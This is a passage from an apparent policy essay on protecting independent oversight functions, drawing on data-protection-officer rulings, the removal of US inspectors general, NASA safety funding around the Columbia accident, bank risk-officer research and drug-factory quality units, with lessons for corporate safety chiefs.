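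The CJEU ruled that national law may require just cause even when the dismissal has nothing to do with the officer's work. But it may not force a company to keep an officer who no longer has the professional qualities the job requires, or who does not carry out the job in line with the GDPR. The Federal Labour Court then confirmed that the dismissal was invalid.

Nobody in this case had to show that Leistritz wanted to silence its officer, which is the main practical advantage of a for-cause rule. The company may have had an honest business reason for outsourcing the work. If so, the rule made it keep an arrangement it had good reason to change, and the same will sometimes happen to other companies.

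### When another post creates a conflict of interest

Dual-hatting means giving one person both an oversight role and a role in the activity overseen. It can make an officer useless even if nobody dismisses them, because people seldom find fault with their own decisions. The CJEU considered the issue in a case involving X-FAB Dresden, whose data protection officer also chaired the works council, which represents the company's employees. In December 2017, at the request of the data protection authority in the state of Thuringia, X-FAB removed him as data protection officer. He sued to keep the role and won in two German courts. X-FAB appealed, arguing that the two posts were incompatible.

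The CJEU's *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023) explains that data protection officers may hold other posts, but not one in which they would determine "the objectives and methods of processing personal data", because they have to review those choices independently. National courts must decide each case on its facts, including the company's structure and policies. The ruling also limits job protection by barring national laws from keeping an officer in place if a conflict of interest prevents that officer from acting independently.

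The Federal Labour Court applied this test later in 2023 and decided in X-FAB's favour. It held that chairing a works council is typically incompatible with being the data protection officer, because the council decides which data about employees to request and how to use them.

Other oversight functions could use the same test. The designer would list the decisions the officer makes in the second post and check whether the officer's own reviews cover any of them. A safety officer who also sets the launch schedule would fail, while one who also runs first-aid training would probably pass. It is best to apply the test before appointing the officer to the second post, because a company that lets a protected officer take on a conflicting post creates a legitimate ground for dismissal. An unscrupulous company could do this deliberately, so the officer should have the right to refuse a second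 post.

### US inspectors general

The president appoints the inspectors general of the largest US federal agencies and can remove them. The Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025) places their protection between unrestricted removal and removal only for cause. Since 2008 the president has had to notify both houses of Congress at least 30 days before removing an inspector general, and since 2022 the notice has had to include a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons."

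The 2022 law also addressed some ways around the 30-day notice period. Previously, a president could announce a removal and immediately put the inspector on leave for those 30 days. The law generally prohibits this unless the inspector poses a threat to employees or to the government's interests. An acting replacement must come from an inspector general's office and report to Congress within 15 days on the work under way when the inspector left.

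None of this restricts the grounds for removal. *Congress's Anti-Removal Power in Action*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, quotes the lawyers Bob Bauer and Jack Goldsmith, who expected the demand for fuller reasons to have "little if any impact" on removals by itself. They thought it was useful because it gave Congress more information with which to respond. In the first notice under the new rule, in March 2024, President Biden told Congress that he intended to remove the inspector general of the Railroad Retirement Board. He gave more detail than earlier presidents had, including about a misconduct investigation, but Senator Chuck Grassley still considered the explanation inadequate.

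On January 24, 2025, four days after returning to office, President Trump removed more than a dozen inspectors general without notifying Congress. They learned of it from a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, wrote to the president to request the notice and the reasons for the removals. Eight of the inspectors general sued.

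Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September 2025 that it was "obvious" that the president had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate the inspectors. She reasoned that the president could give notice and remove them again 30 days later, and that losing those 30 days was not the irreparable harm they needed to show (Government Executive, *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides*, 2025). She put off deciding whether the government owed them back pay because the Supreme Court was about to hear a related case, *Trump v. Slaughter*.

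The Supreme Court decided that case on June 29, 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), it ruled six to three that Congress cannot bar the president from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. On the same day, it upheld for-cause protection for governors of the Federal Reserve because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". Neither ruling decided the position of inspectors general. Reformers had long proposed that Congress allow their removal only for cause, but such a law looks more vulnerable after *Slaughter*. In July 2026 Reyes told both sides in the inspectors' case to prepare for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. By then, 18 months after the removals, the court had granted the inspectors no relief.

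### What a protection is worth without reinstatement

The inspectors' case shows that a purely procedural protection may do little for an officer in court. If an employer can dismiss an officer for any reason after 30 days, an employer who does not wait the 30 days has deprived the officer of a month in the job. A court that sees the harm this way may award a month's pay, but it is unlikely to reinstate the officer in a post that the employer can lawfully take away a month later.

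The rule may still have helped politically, because Congress could use the notice period to ask what the inspector had been investigating and whether the work would continue. But the history of the office suggests that presidents' fear of a political reaction mattered more than the formal notice. In 1981 Ronald Reagan removed all 15 inspectors general, and leading members of both parties objected. He renominated five of them, and until 2025 his successors kept inspectors in place when they took office, even though there was no 30-day rule for most of those years. In 2025 the rule did not stop a president who was willing to face the reaction.

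The constitutional argument in *Slaughter* concerns the president's power over the executive branch, so it does not prevent a company from promising its safety chief a five-year term or dismissal only for cause. The company should also specify what happens if it breaks the promise. In Leistritz's case, German law made the dismissal void, so the officer's contract continued. A company can aim for the same result by stating in the safety chief's contract that a dismissal has no effect until the board has voted, and that the chief keeps access to staff and systems until then.

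Compensating a dismissed officer is a weaker remedy than suspending the decision the officer was holding up. Suppose an officer earns $500,000 a year and loses the job two years into a five-year term. Paying out the remaining three years costs $1.5 million, which is very little for a company that expects to earn $100 million from the launch the officer was holding up. If the launch were instead suspended until the board had heard the officer's objection and chosen a successor, the chief executive would gain no time by dismissing the officer.

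### The cost of strong protection

Stronger protection makes it harder to remove an officer who is bad at the job. A safety chief who does not understand the technology may hold up harmless products and miss dangerous ones. Engineers will learn to give such a person as little information as possible, and good reviewers on the staff may leave. The CJEU's *Leistritz* ruling mentions a minority view among German lawyers that strong protection puts economic pressure on a company to keep a data protection officer for a long time once it has appointed one.

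Strong protection against removal may also affect whom a company appoints. A chief executive has a reason to prefer a mild candidate to a demanding one if the appointment will be hard to undo. If the company has already chosen badly, the protection makes that person harder to replace. At HBOS, a for-cause rule introduced after Moore left would have protected his inexperienced successors.

A rule that allows removal only for cause is less likely to protect an incompetent head if poor performance counts as a cause. A 2020 bill on inspectors general, summarised by the Congressional Research Service (2020), would have allowed removal for permanent incapacity, neglect of duty, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority and inefficiency, among other grounds. The president would have had to document the cause and give the documents to Congress.

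"Inefficiency" could also describe careful work, since a reviewer who asks for two more weeks of testing looks inefficient to a product team. The board should therefore decide in advance how it will judge performance, for example by whether reviews finish on schedule and whether outside experts find the reasoning sound. It should not allow the officer's conclusions to count as a cause for removal. An executive whose project the officer has criticised should not decide whether the officer meets the standard.

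With a fixed term, a mediocre officer eventually leaves without anyone having to prove poor performance. This is kinder to the officer and avoids an argument, but it can be slow. A board that recognises its mistake one year into a five-year term has four years to wait, so it also needs the power to remove the officer for cause. Renewable terms bring back some of the original problem, because an officer who wants a second term may become more agreeable towards the end of the first. A single, longer term avoids that, though the officer will still need another job afterwards. If that job is likely to be in the same company, the officer may go easy on future bosses, as internal auditors did in one of the experiments on reporting lines.

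The EU combines these protections for the data protection officers of its own institutions. They serve terms of three to five years, which the institution can renew. It can dismiss them early only if they no longer meet the conditions for the job and the European Data Protection Supervisor, an outside authority, consents. Requiring outside consent makes it harder to pass off retaliation as a performance problem, while the institution can still remove someone who cannot do the job. A company could copy most of this arrangement, with a regulator or an independent director in the supervisor's place. An independent director is the weaker choice if the chief executive or a controlling shareholder can replace that director.

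### Vacancies

A company can also lose its oversight officer without unfairly dismissing anyone. At Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank with about $210 billion in assets, the chief risk officer stepped down in April 2022, and a successor did not take over until January 2023. During those months the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate by about four percentage points, which reduced the value of the bank's long-term bonds. In March 2023 depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank failed.

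The Federal Reserve's review of the failure describes how, in April 2022, the bank changed its model of interest-rate risk to assume that depositors would leave their money in the bank for longer. This lowered the measured risk without changing the bank's actual position, and a strong risk officer might have challenged it. But the vacancy cannot explain the whole failure. The bank had bought most of those bonds while it still had a chief risk officer, and the review also blames the board, senior managers and the Federal Reserve's supervisors.

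Vacancies can also follow a mass removal. CREW's *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant* (2026) counts 55% of the 38 presidentially appointed inspector general posts as vacant at the end of 2025. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration’s Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries* argues that the remaining offices have been quiet about misconduct in the administration. Both organisations criticise the president's policies, and a quiet office may have found less to report. Still, acting inspectors have good reason to be careful. According to Government Executive, the acting inspector general at the Education Department told Congress that officials were stonewalling an investigation into the effects of staff cuts there. Trump later replaced the acting head of that office, as the law allowed.

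Removal rules usually do not say how long a post may stay empty, so the designer has to add a limit. The board can set a deadline, perhaps 90 days, for choosing a permanent successor. It can also name a deputy in advance who takes over with full powers on the day the officer leaves, and give that deputy the same protection from dismissal. The deputy should not depend on the chief executive for the permanent job, since that would give the deputy a reason to please the chief executive while filling in. If there is no deputy, any decision that needs the officer's consent should go to the board until someone fills the post, so that the company cannot avoid its own safety review by delaying the hire.

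## Securing budget, pay and competent staff

An officer with a secure job and a direct line to the board may still lack the staff to review launches properly. Suppose a safety team has six engineers and a proper review takes one engineer a month, so the team can do 72 reviews a year. If the company doubles its launches from 72 to 144 a year without enlarging the team, each review gets half the time. The team's charter hasn't changed, and the chief executive can still truthfully tell the board that the team reviews every launch.

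Rules on resources are usually too vague to prevent this. The GDPR requires an organisation to give its data protection officer the "necessary" resources, but the organisation is the first to judge what is necessary. In January 2024 the European Data Protection Board listed insufficient resources among the problems that Europe's data protection authorities had found in a joint survey. An officer who has half a day a week to cover a company's hundreds of databases won't have time to check most of them.

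The function's designers must therefore decide who sets its budget, whether anyone can cut it during the year, what staff bonuses depend on, and where staff work next.

### NASA before the Columbia accident

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke apart during re-entry on February 1, killing all seven astronauts. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

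Part of the trouble was that NASA's Shuttle Program supplied most of the money for the safety engineers who were supposed to check its work and challenge its managers. The engineers worked in offices at field centres such as Johnson in Houston, but how much safety work a programme could buy from a centre depended on the programme's own funding.

After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority across NASA and enough staff to use it. NASA created an office at headquarters that July, but programmes and centres continued to fund safety work elsewhere in the agency. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that NASA still had no independent and effective safety organisation, and called for central funding. It reported that most of NASA's safety managers thought this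 would secure their independence. NASA did not make the change, and the Columbia investigators found the same problem in 2003.

The safety offices were short of expertise as well. From 1996 NASA handed much of the shuttle's operation to a single contractor, and its own technical knowledge of safety shrank. By 2003 the Shuttle Program's manager, who was responsible for the shuttle's overall safety, had a safety staff of one. According to the investigators, safety staff could either approve the programme's engineering analyses without question or argue against them in meetings where the other side almost always had more information.

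An expert reviewer might have challenged the analysis of the foam strike. Boeing engineers in Houston estimated the damage with a model called Crater, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater was designed for. They had recently taken over this work from a more experienced team in California, and this was their first mission without that team's guidance. The Shuttle Program had predicted that the move would increase risk, but nobody consulted the California team. Safety staff were present in the groups that handled the foam strike, but they stayed largely silent and added no checks of their own.

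The Columbia Accident Investigation Board argued that cost and schedule pressure can influence safety staff unintentionally when they depend on a programme for money and cannot do detailed analyses themselves. Its argument did not rely on a manager having threatened to cut the safety budget. This is plausible, but independent funding alone might not have saved Columbia, because engineers with their own budget and no better understanding of Crater, the model used to estimate debris damage, could have accepted the same reassuring result.

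The investigators contrasted NASA with the Aerospace Corporation, an outside organisation that checks rockets for the US Air Force before launch. The corporation had its own laboratories and about 2,200 technical staff, 70% of them with a master's degree or doctorate, and it faced no cost or schedule pressure. The launches it checked had a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The checking may not explain the whole difference, because the Air Force may also have chosen more reliable rockets or spent more on each one.

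### What NASA built afterwards

The investigators recommended a technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or programme costs. They also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

NASA established an Independent Technical Authority. According to a status report on SpaceRef, the task group that assessed the agency's preparations to fly again felt that NASA had met the intent of the management recommendations. NASA also created an Engineering and Safety Center, which it described as drawing on specialists from across the country for independent tests and analyses (NASA, 2004). That addressed the shortage of expertise as well as the conflict over money.

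NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* divide technical authority into engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine. NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer* explains that this authority passes from the agency's administrator, through senior technical officials and the directors of the field centres, to selected individuals. Programme managers are not part of that chain. NASA's *Safety, Security, and Mission Services* budget covers the headquarters offices that lead this work, including the Engineering and Safety Center, so those offices do not have to sell their services to a programme.

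In 2017 NASA began to review whether it was still meeting the Columbia investigators' intent, and the review covered the sources and amounts of funding (NASA, 2018). The agency's Mission Support Council decided to leave the independent funding model unchanged (NASA, 2018). The decision is a good sign, since reforms made after an accident often fade once the people who remember it have left.

The shuttle's later record cannot show whether the reform made flights safer. The shuttle flew 22 more times before it retired in 2011, all without loss of life. But NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and even at that rate it had about a two-in-three chance of completing the next 22 without losing another.

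Central funding also protects safety staff only from the programmes, because Congress or the agency's leaders can still cut the central budget. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026) reports that NASA's safety panel was worried that budget and workforce reductions were eroding safety margins on the International Space Station. The panel also stressed the need for a strong, independent technical authority as the agency relies more on commercial companies.

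### The pay and standing of bank risk officers

The evidence from banks is more systematic, though it concerns the standing of the risk function more than its budget. Ellul and Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012; published in the Journal of Finance in 2013) studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the assets in the US banking system at the end of 2007. It tests whether strong risk functions reduce large losses, or whether banks appoint risk managers to satisfy supervisors and leave the real power with traders and executives.

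They used public filings to score each bank on six measures for every year from 1994 to 2009.

| Measure | Average over all banks and years |
|---|---|
| The bank has a chief risk officer or equivalent | 80.6% |
| That officer is an executive officer of the bank | 40.2% |
| That officer is one of the five highest-paid executives | 20.5% |
| The officer's pay, without shares and options, relative to the chief executive's total pay | 31.3% |
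| At least one independent director on the board's risk committee has financial experience | 30.7% |
| The risk committee met more often than the average for that year | 43.9% |

The risk management index combines the six measures using principal component analysis, which chooses weights that capture as much of their shared variation as possible. This avoids a judgment about which measure matters most, but the weights reflect how closely the features go together at real banks, not how much each one reduces risk.

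The pay ratio is meant to measure the risk officer's power. If the officer earns $600,000 in salary and bonus and the chief executive earns $3 million in total, the ratio is 20%. But companies have to disclose the pay of only their five highest-paid executives, and most risk officers were not among them. Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that these officers earned slightly less than the fifth-highest-paid executive. Where a bank had no risk officer, they used the finance chief's pay or a similar estimate. These assumptions make weak risk functions look stronger than they are, which should make a link between the index and risk harder to find.

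Their main outcome was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 12 or 13 days). That loss averaged 4.7% a day. Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, as well as fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns. An increase of one standard deviation in the index was associated with tail risk about 11% lower and return on assets 89% higher, the latter relative to its average for those two years. The researchers warn against relying on such large estimates from a simple comparison of banks in a crisis.

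The study also tested whether strong risk functions had kept banks away from the riskier mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis. The initial results suggested they had, but the link disappeared once the analysis accounted for the biggest banks' disproportionately large holdings. The study therefore does not show what the risk officers at the more successful banks did differently.

Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, a one-standard-deviation increase in the index was associated with 5.4% lower tail risk when comparing different banks, and 13.2% lower when comparing each bank with itself in other years. For an average bank, that means losing about 4.4% or 4.1% on a bad day instead of 4.7%. This benefit is modest, and the estimates are more believable than those from the crisis.

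The causation could run the other way, or something else could drive both risk and the index. Ellul and Yerramilli related each year's tail risk to the previous year's index, so that this year's losses could not have affected the score. Comparing a bank with itself over time removes the effect of any lasting caution in its culture. It does not rule out the possibility that a bank's leaders became more cautious and, at the same time, reduced risk and strengthened the risk function.

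To address that, they used an instrument, which Aebi and colleagues had lacked. Many banks had strengthened their functions between 1998 and 2000, after a financial crisis in Russia and a US law that relaxed restrictions on what banks could do. For each bank, the researchers took the average change over that period at other banks of similar size. This average predicted the bank's own index in later years, but the bank's own decisions could hardly have caused it. Using only the part of the index that other banks' changes predicted, they still found that a stronger function went with lower tail risk. The result also held in a model that accounted for each bank's tail risk in the previous two years.

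These tests are good but not conclusive. Banks of similar size often have similar businesses and face similar supervision, so whatever led a bank's peers to reform may also have reduced that bank's own risk in some other way. The researchers conclude only that shifts in risk appetite can't fully explain the link.

A bank that raises its risk officer's salary and changes nothing else has little reason to expect fewer losses. When the researchers replaced the index with separate measures of pay and of the board's risk committee, a higher pay ratio went with better profits in the crisis, while lower tail risk and fewer bad loans went mainly with a better committee. Neither measure had a detectable link with tail risk when they compared each bank with itself over time. High pay may be a sign that a bank takes its risk officer seriously, as a senior title can be, and Aebi and colleagues found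 no detectable benefit from the title alone.

Share prices give executives little reason to maintain a strong risk function in good times. Banks that scored higher on the index had better share returns during the crisis, but there was no such link in ordinary years. A chief executive who cuts the risk function in a boom will probably hear no complaints from investors until the next crash.

### Why independence and competence have to occur together

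Rating internal audit with an index that adds up its features seems to be a mistake, because strength in one feature can then make up for weakness in another. Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues (2016) argue in *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* that an auditor needs both the competence to find an error in the accounts and the independence to report it to the audit committee or the outside auditor. The error stays in the accounts if the auditor misses it or keeps quiet about it.

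The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Each cell gives the share of all errors that the auditors find and report.

| | Low independence: auditors report 20% of what they find | High independence: auditors report 90% of what they find |
|---|---|---|
| **Low competence:** auditors find 20% of errors | 4% | 18% |
| **High competence:** auditors find 80% of errors | 16% | 72% |

Suppose a company hires better auditors and moves from the top row to the bottom row. If the auditors are afraid of management, the audit committee learns of 12 more errors in every 100. If they are independent, it learns of 54 more, which is more than four times as many for the same hiring budget.

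To test the idea, Abbott and colleagues surveyed 189 heads of internal audit at Fortune 1000 companies about the 2009 financial year. They measured competence by the average hourly cost of the audit resources in the budget, and independence by asking whether the audit committee or management had more influence over several aspects of internal audit. The formal reporting line would have been useless as a measure of independence, because 96% of audit heads in an earlier survey said they reported to the audit committee.

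The researchers then looked at the companies' abnormal accruals. Accruals are the part of reported profit that has not yet turned into cash, such as sales on credit, and unusually large ones can mean that managers have manipulated the figures. The results supported the multiplying model, in which competence and independence each help only when the other is present. This may explain why earlier researchers, who added the two together in a single score, found mixed results.

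The study covers one year, so its result may simply reflect that well-run companies tend to have both good auditors and good accounts. Hourly cost is also a rough measure of competence, since an auditor in New York costs more than an equally good one in Ohio. *Internal Audit Competency and Financial Reporting Quality* measures competence more directly, using LinkedIn data to follow individual auditors over time. Companies whose audit staff were more experienced, better educated and more numerous had better financial reporting, with fewer misstatements and serious control weaknesses. Companies also invested in more competent auditors after such failures, which suggests that the money often arrives too late to prevent them. This pattern would make some troubled companies look well staffed, so a simple comparison may understate what good staff contribute.

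### Internal audit as a training post

A company can hire capable auditors and still weaken their independence by planning to move them into management. *Rotational Internal Audit Programs and Financial Reporting Quality* (Christ, Masli and colleagues, 2015) cites a report by the Institute of Internal Auditors that most Fortune 500 companies systematically move auditors into operational management. The practice attracts ambitious recruits, and managers who have worked in audit know what good controls look like. But it also gives auditors a reason to be lenient with managers they may later work for.

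Christ and colleagues interviewed 11 heads of audit and two audit committee chairs, then tested what they learned on company data. Companies that rotated their internal auditors had significantly lower financial reporting quality. The harm was smaller where the leadership of internal audit stayed consistent, where the audit committee supervised it well, and where management provided oversight and direction. The benefit of management's involvement is surprising if the problem is that auditors want to please managers. Perhaps some of the harm comes from inexperience, because staff who leave after two or three years need more guidance than permanent ones.

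Earlier work by Messier and colleagues (2011) points more towards lost independence. They found that outside auditors considered internal auditors in training posts less objective, though no less competent, and charged higher fees to companies that used internal audit in this way. These findings show how outsiders saw the internal auditors, not whether the internal auditors missed errors. A gaming-industry experiment by Hoos and colleagues (2018) gives more direct evidence. Auditors in a training post leaned towards management's view unless they reported to the board, which suggests that a company with a rotation programme particularly needs a board reporting line.

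The risk is greatest when the head of audit is also on rotation from another department and expects to return to it. FM magazine lists safeguards from the Institute of Internal Auditors for this case. The audit committee should help choose and evaluate the head, and should pay special attention to how internal audit covers that department. If possible, the head should report to someone outside it, so a head who came from finance would not report to the finance chief.

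A company can extend this to the rest of the staff by keeping them off reviews of their previous unit and of any unit that is considering hiring them. It also needs a permanent core of reviewers, with promotions and salaries that make it reasonable to stay. Safety careers at NASA had lost prestige by 2003, and good engineers in that position have a strong reason to move to a programme.

Oversight staff can rotate into operational posts without working for the people they review. The Columbia investigators admired Naval Reactors, the organisation responsible for the US Navy's nuclear propulsion, which regularly moved key headquarters staff into field positions to keep their knowledge current. An auditor could similarly spend six months working in a factory while still answering to the head of audit.

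### Bonuses and shares

Safety reviewers with permanent jobs may still lose money by objecting. Suppose a reviewer earns $200,000 a year and owns company shares worth $1 million. If a launch would raise the share price by 10%, blocking it costs the reviewer $100,000, or half a year's salary. A bonus tied to the product division's revenue creates the same problem more visibly. In 2009 the Financial Stability Forum, the predecessor of the FSB, told banks to set the pay of risk and control staff independently of the business areas they oversee.

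If the engineers who build a product receive shares worth more than their salaries, a safety team that is barred from offering shares will struggle to hire people who understand the product as well as those engineers do. The company can pay reviewers more in cash, or give them shares that they must hold for several years, so that they bear some of the loss if a product they approved later causes harm. Long holding periods only partly remove the incentive to approve risky launches, because most launches go well and a reviewer can still expect to gain by approving a risky one.

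Bonuses should not depend on the number of objections either, since this would reward false alarms. The board can judge a sample of reviews, including some that found no problem, on the quality of their evidence and reasoning. It should also check what happened to people after they objected, including their later assignments as well as their pay and bonuses. Walton College's *When Reporting Internal Control Problems Costs Audit Partners* warns that partners at outside audit firms may suffer in their later assignments after reporting a client's weaknesses, which could discourage them from reporting again.

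### Setting and protecting the budget

The board should approve the function's budget, as the Institute of Internal Auditors requires for internal audit. It needs to see both the function head's request and management's proposal, because otherwise a head who expects a refusal may trim the request before any director sees it. The request should state how many reviews the function expects to do, how long each will take and what skills it needs. It should also cover equipment and tests, including computing power at an AI company, because a reviewer who can't run independent tests has to rely on the business's results.

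A budget may be cut during the year even after the board approves it. A company-wide hiring freeze, for example, would stop a safety team with three vacancies from filling them, even though nobody targeted the team. Cuts and hiring freezes that affect the function should therefore need the board's consent. In a real emergency the board may have to agree, but it should first ask the function's head which reviews the function will drop or shorten. The budget also has to rise with the workload. If the company adds launches mid-year, it can provide more reviewers or delay some of the launches.

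A protected budget can also lead to waste. The function may add forms and meetings that don't make anyone safer, and business units that pay nothing for reviews may ask for too many. Charging them for reviews would bring back the arrangement that failed at NASA. A better safeguard is to have outside specialists repeat a few reviews every year or two, and to let the board move money away from work that yields no useful findings.

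## Deciding what the function may block

A safety team with enough money and expertise may conclude that a product is not fit to release, but whether it can block the release depends on its decision right, meaning its formal power over the decision. If the team can only advise, the project manager may release the product anyway, whereas if it holds a veto, the company has to wait until the team consents.

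### Five decision rights

Suppose a company plans to launch a product on Friday, and on Tuesday its safety team finds a fault. The table shows what each decision right would mean, from weakest to strongest.

| Decision right | Who has to act | Record left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The safety team has to persuade the project manager | A memo, or nothing if the team gave its advice in a meeting |
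| Advice that needs a written answer | The team has to object, and the manager has to reply before launching | The objection and the manager's reasons |
| Required sign-off, with override by a named superior | The manager has to get the team's signature or ask the superior for an override | A signature, or an override with the superior's name on it |
| Veto that only the board can lift | The chief executive has to put the case to the board | Board papers and a vote |
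| Veto without appeal | The manager has to fix the fault or drop the launch | The refusal, and evidence of any repair |

The biggest step is from advice to required sign-off, because it reverses what happens when the team does nothing. The team may stay silent because it is overworked or afraid to annoy the project manager. If it only advises, the launch goes ahead anyway, but if its signature is required, the launch waits and the project manager has to ask for a decision. The testers who disliked OpenAI's new version of GPT-4o in April 2025 could only advise.

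Requiring managers to answer objections in writing takes little effort and improves on plain advice. A manager who has to write down reasons may notice that they are weak, and after an accident investigators can see who knew about the fault. But a busy manager can write "risk accepted" under every objection, so somebody senior has to read the answers from time to time.

An override is a decision by someone more senior to proceed against the function's finding. The rules should specify which post holds this power, because otherwise the project manager can try several executives until one agrees. Whoever holds the post should also be somewhat insulated from pressure to meet the launch date. If that person overrides nine refusals in ten, the function is effectively only advisory.

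When only the board can lift a veto on a launch, the chief executive has to defend the launch to the directors. Some chief executives would rather fix the fault than do that. The directors also need to hear from the safety team at short notice, or they will judge the case on the chief executive's summary alone.

Even if a veto cannot be appealed, the company can avoid it by rewriting the safety standard so that the fault no longer counts, or by reclassifying the product so that it does not need approval. Whoever designs the veto therefore has to decide who controls the standard and the list of products that need approval.

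### A German bank's risk managers

The best causal evidence on vetoes comes from *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015), which used about 75,000 mortgage applications to a large German bank to measure how requiring a risk manager's approval affected defaults.

Berg's working paper of January 2014 describes how a bank approves home loans. A loan officer enters the applicant's details, and the bank's software calculates a credit rating, from 1 (best) to 12, and the size of the loan as a share of the home's value. Loan officers can approve the safer applications themselves. The riskier ones go to a risk manager, who never meets the borrower but reads the file, questions the loan officer by phone or email, and makes the final decision. The bank rewards loan officers for the volume they lend and pays risk managers a fixed salary.

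In one case, a couple aged 45 wanted to buy an old house. They had no savings to put towards it and were still paying for two expensive cars. The loan officer had left out the cost of repairs the house clearly needed, and the risk manager turned down the application.

The risk managers saw only the riskier applications, so a simple comparison of default rates is a poor measure of their effect. Of the loans they approved, 3.18% defaulted within two years, against 2.81% of the loans that loan officers approved alone. To account for the difference in applications, Berg used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off because they should otherwise be much alike.

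After the bank moved its cut-off in May 2009, a loan for between 90% and 100% of a home's value needed a risk manager's approval if the borrower had a rating of 6, but not if the rating was 5. The table shows the share of these loans that defaulted within two years.

| Date of application | Rating 5 | Rating 6 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2008 to April 2009, when neither group needed approval | 9.36% | 14.15% |
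| May 2009 to September 2011, when only rating 6 needed approval | 4.36% | 2.54% |

Defaults fell in both groups as the economy recovered. But borrowers with a rating of 6 are worse risks, and before the change they defaulted more often. Afterwards they defaulted less often than the better-rated borrowers whom no risk manager had checked.

Berg estimates that at this cut-off, the risk managers' involvement reduced the odds of default by 66%. Berg also compared all loan types that newly needed approval with those whose treatment stayed the same, and found a reduction of almost 60%. Defaults also dropped suddenly in May 2009, which a gradual economic recovery would not explain.

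Loan officers could have spoiled the comparison by adjusting an applicant's details until the software let them approve the loan alone. Berg, Puri and Rocholl found in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* that loan officers did enter data repeatedly to move loans over a cut-off, and that loans with more attempts were more likely to default. In the mortgage study, when Berg used the figures that officers had entered first, the estimated effect fell only from 3.3 percentage points to 2.9.

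The risk managers could halve defaults while accepting about 80% of the applications they saw because the ones they rejected were much riskier. For example, if five of 100 applications would end in default and the risk managers reject 20, a 2.5% default rate among the other 80 leaves two defaults. The other three would have come from the 20 rejected applications, which is a rate of 15%. Berg arrives at the same figure and concludes that the rejected loans would very likely have lost the bank money.

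Some of the improvement may have come without any rejections, because loan officers prepare an application differently when they know a sceptic will read it. In slides for a talk in Chicago, Berg compares risk managers to the devil's advocate, the Catholic official who argued against a candidate for sainthood. The Church rarely rejected candidates, but their supporters stayed honest because they expected to be challenged.

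Berg attributes the result to incentives. Risk managers affected the loans of experienced and inexperienced officers about equally, so they were probably not just correcting beginners' mistakes. In *Session on "Risk Management"*, a set of comments on the paper, DeYoung called the results large and very robust but wanted to know more about what explained them.

### From mortgages to rare decisions

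Mortgage vetoes are much easier to evaluate than launch vetoes. At one bank, 8,512 applications needed a risk manager's approval over three and a half years, and the bank knew within a couple of years which loans had gone bad. A safety team might review ten launches a year and expect an accident in one of every hundred, so it could work for a decade without learning whether its refusals were right.

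The bank's risk managers were also unlikely to face pressure from the chief executive, because the average loan sent to them was only about €139,000. The bank's software decided which applications needed their approval, whereas in many companies the people who want to launch a product also decide whether it is risky enough to need a review.

The study compares a veto with no review, so it does not show that advice would have achieved less. But it shows that a reviewer can improve decisions without knowing more than the person proposing them, as long as the reviewer has different incentives and can refuse. Such a veto probably works best when the file contains most of the relevant information, as a mortgage file does. Before the Columbia accident, NASA's safety staff could not have judged the foam strike from the file, because they lacked the expertise to question the analysis in it.

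### Quality units in drug factories

US law requires every drug manufacturer to give an internal unit a veto. Section 211.22 of the federal drug regulations (eCFR, *Responsibilities of quality control unit*) requires a quality control unit with "the responsibility and authority to approve or reject" ingredients, containers, labels and finished drugs. The unit can also examine production records to make sure staff have investigated any errors. The rule gives nobody the power to overturn a rejection, so a plant manager who ships a rejected batch breaks federal rules.

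A veto suits this setting. The unit decides a narrow question, whether a batch meets its specification, and a laboratory test will often settle it. The unit makes this decision constantly, so rejections are routine, and the factory can usually make another batch.

A company can still leave the unit with a veto in name only. An inspection finding published by FDAnews describes a company whose written procedure on quality responsibilities left out the unit's authority to approve and reject batches. Someone outside the unit had reviewed and approved the manufacturing and quality control records for a batch of lidocaine cream, a local anaesthetic, and had released the batch.

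The finding does not suggest that the cream was faulty, and a single inspection cannot show how often batches are released this way. But nobody at this company had to overrule the quality unit, because the batch could be released without its decision. If an outsider had asked how often managers overrode the unit, they could truthfully have answered that they never had. Comparing the signatures on the release records with the unit's staff list would have revealed the problem.

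### The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme

On April 10, 1963, the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard. It had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to the full pressure of the sea. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors had tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic technique, on condition that the tests did not delay the vessel. They found 14% of those substandard, which implies more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine. The Navy believes that at least one joint gave way and flooded the engine room, according to 2003 testimony to Congress by the officer responsible for its submarine safety requirements (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*).

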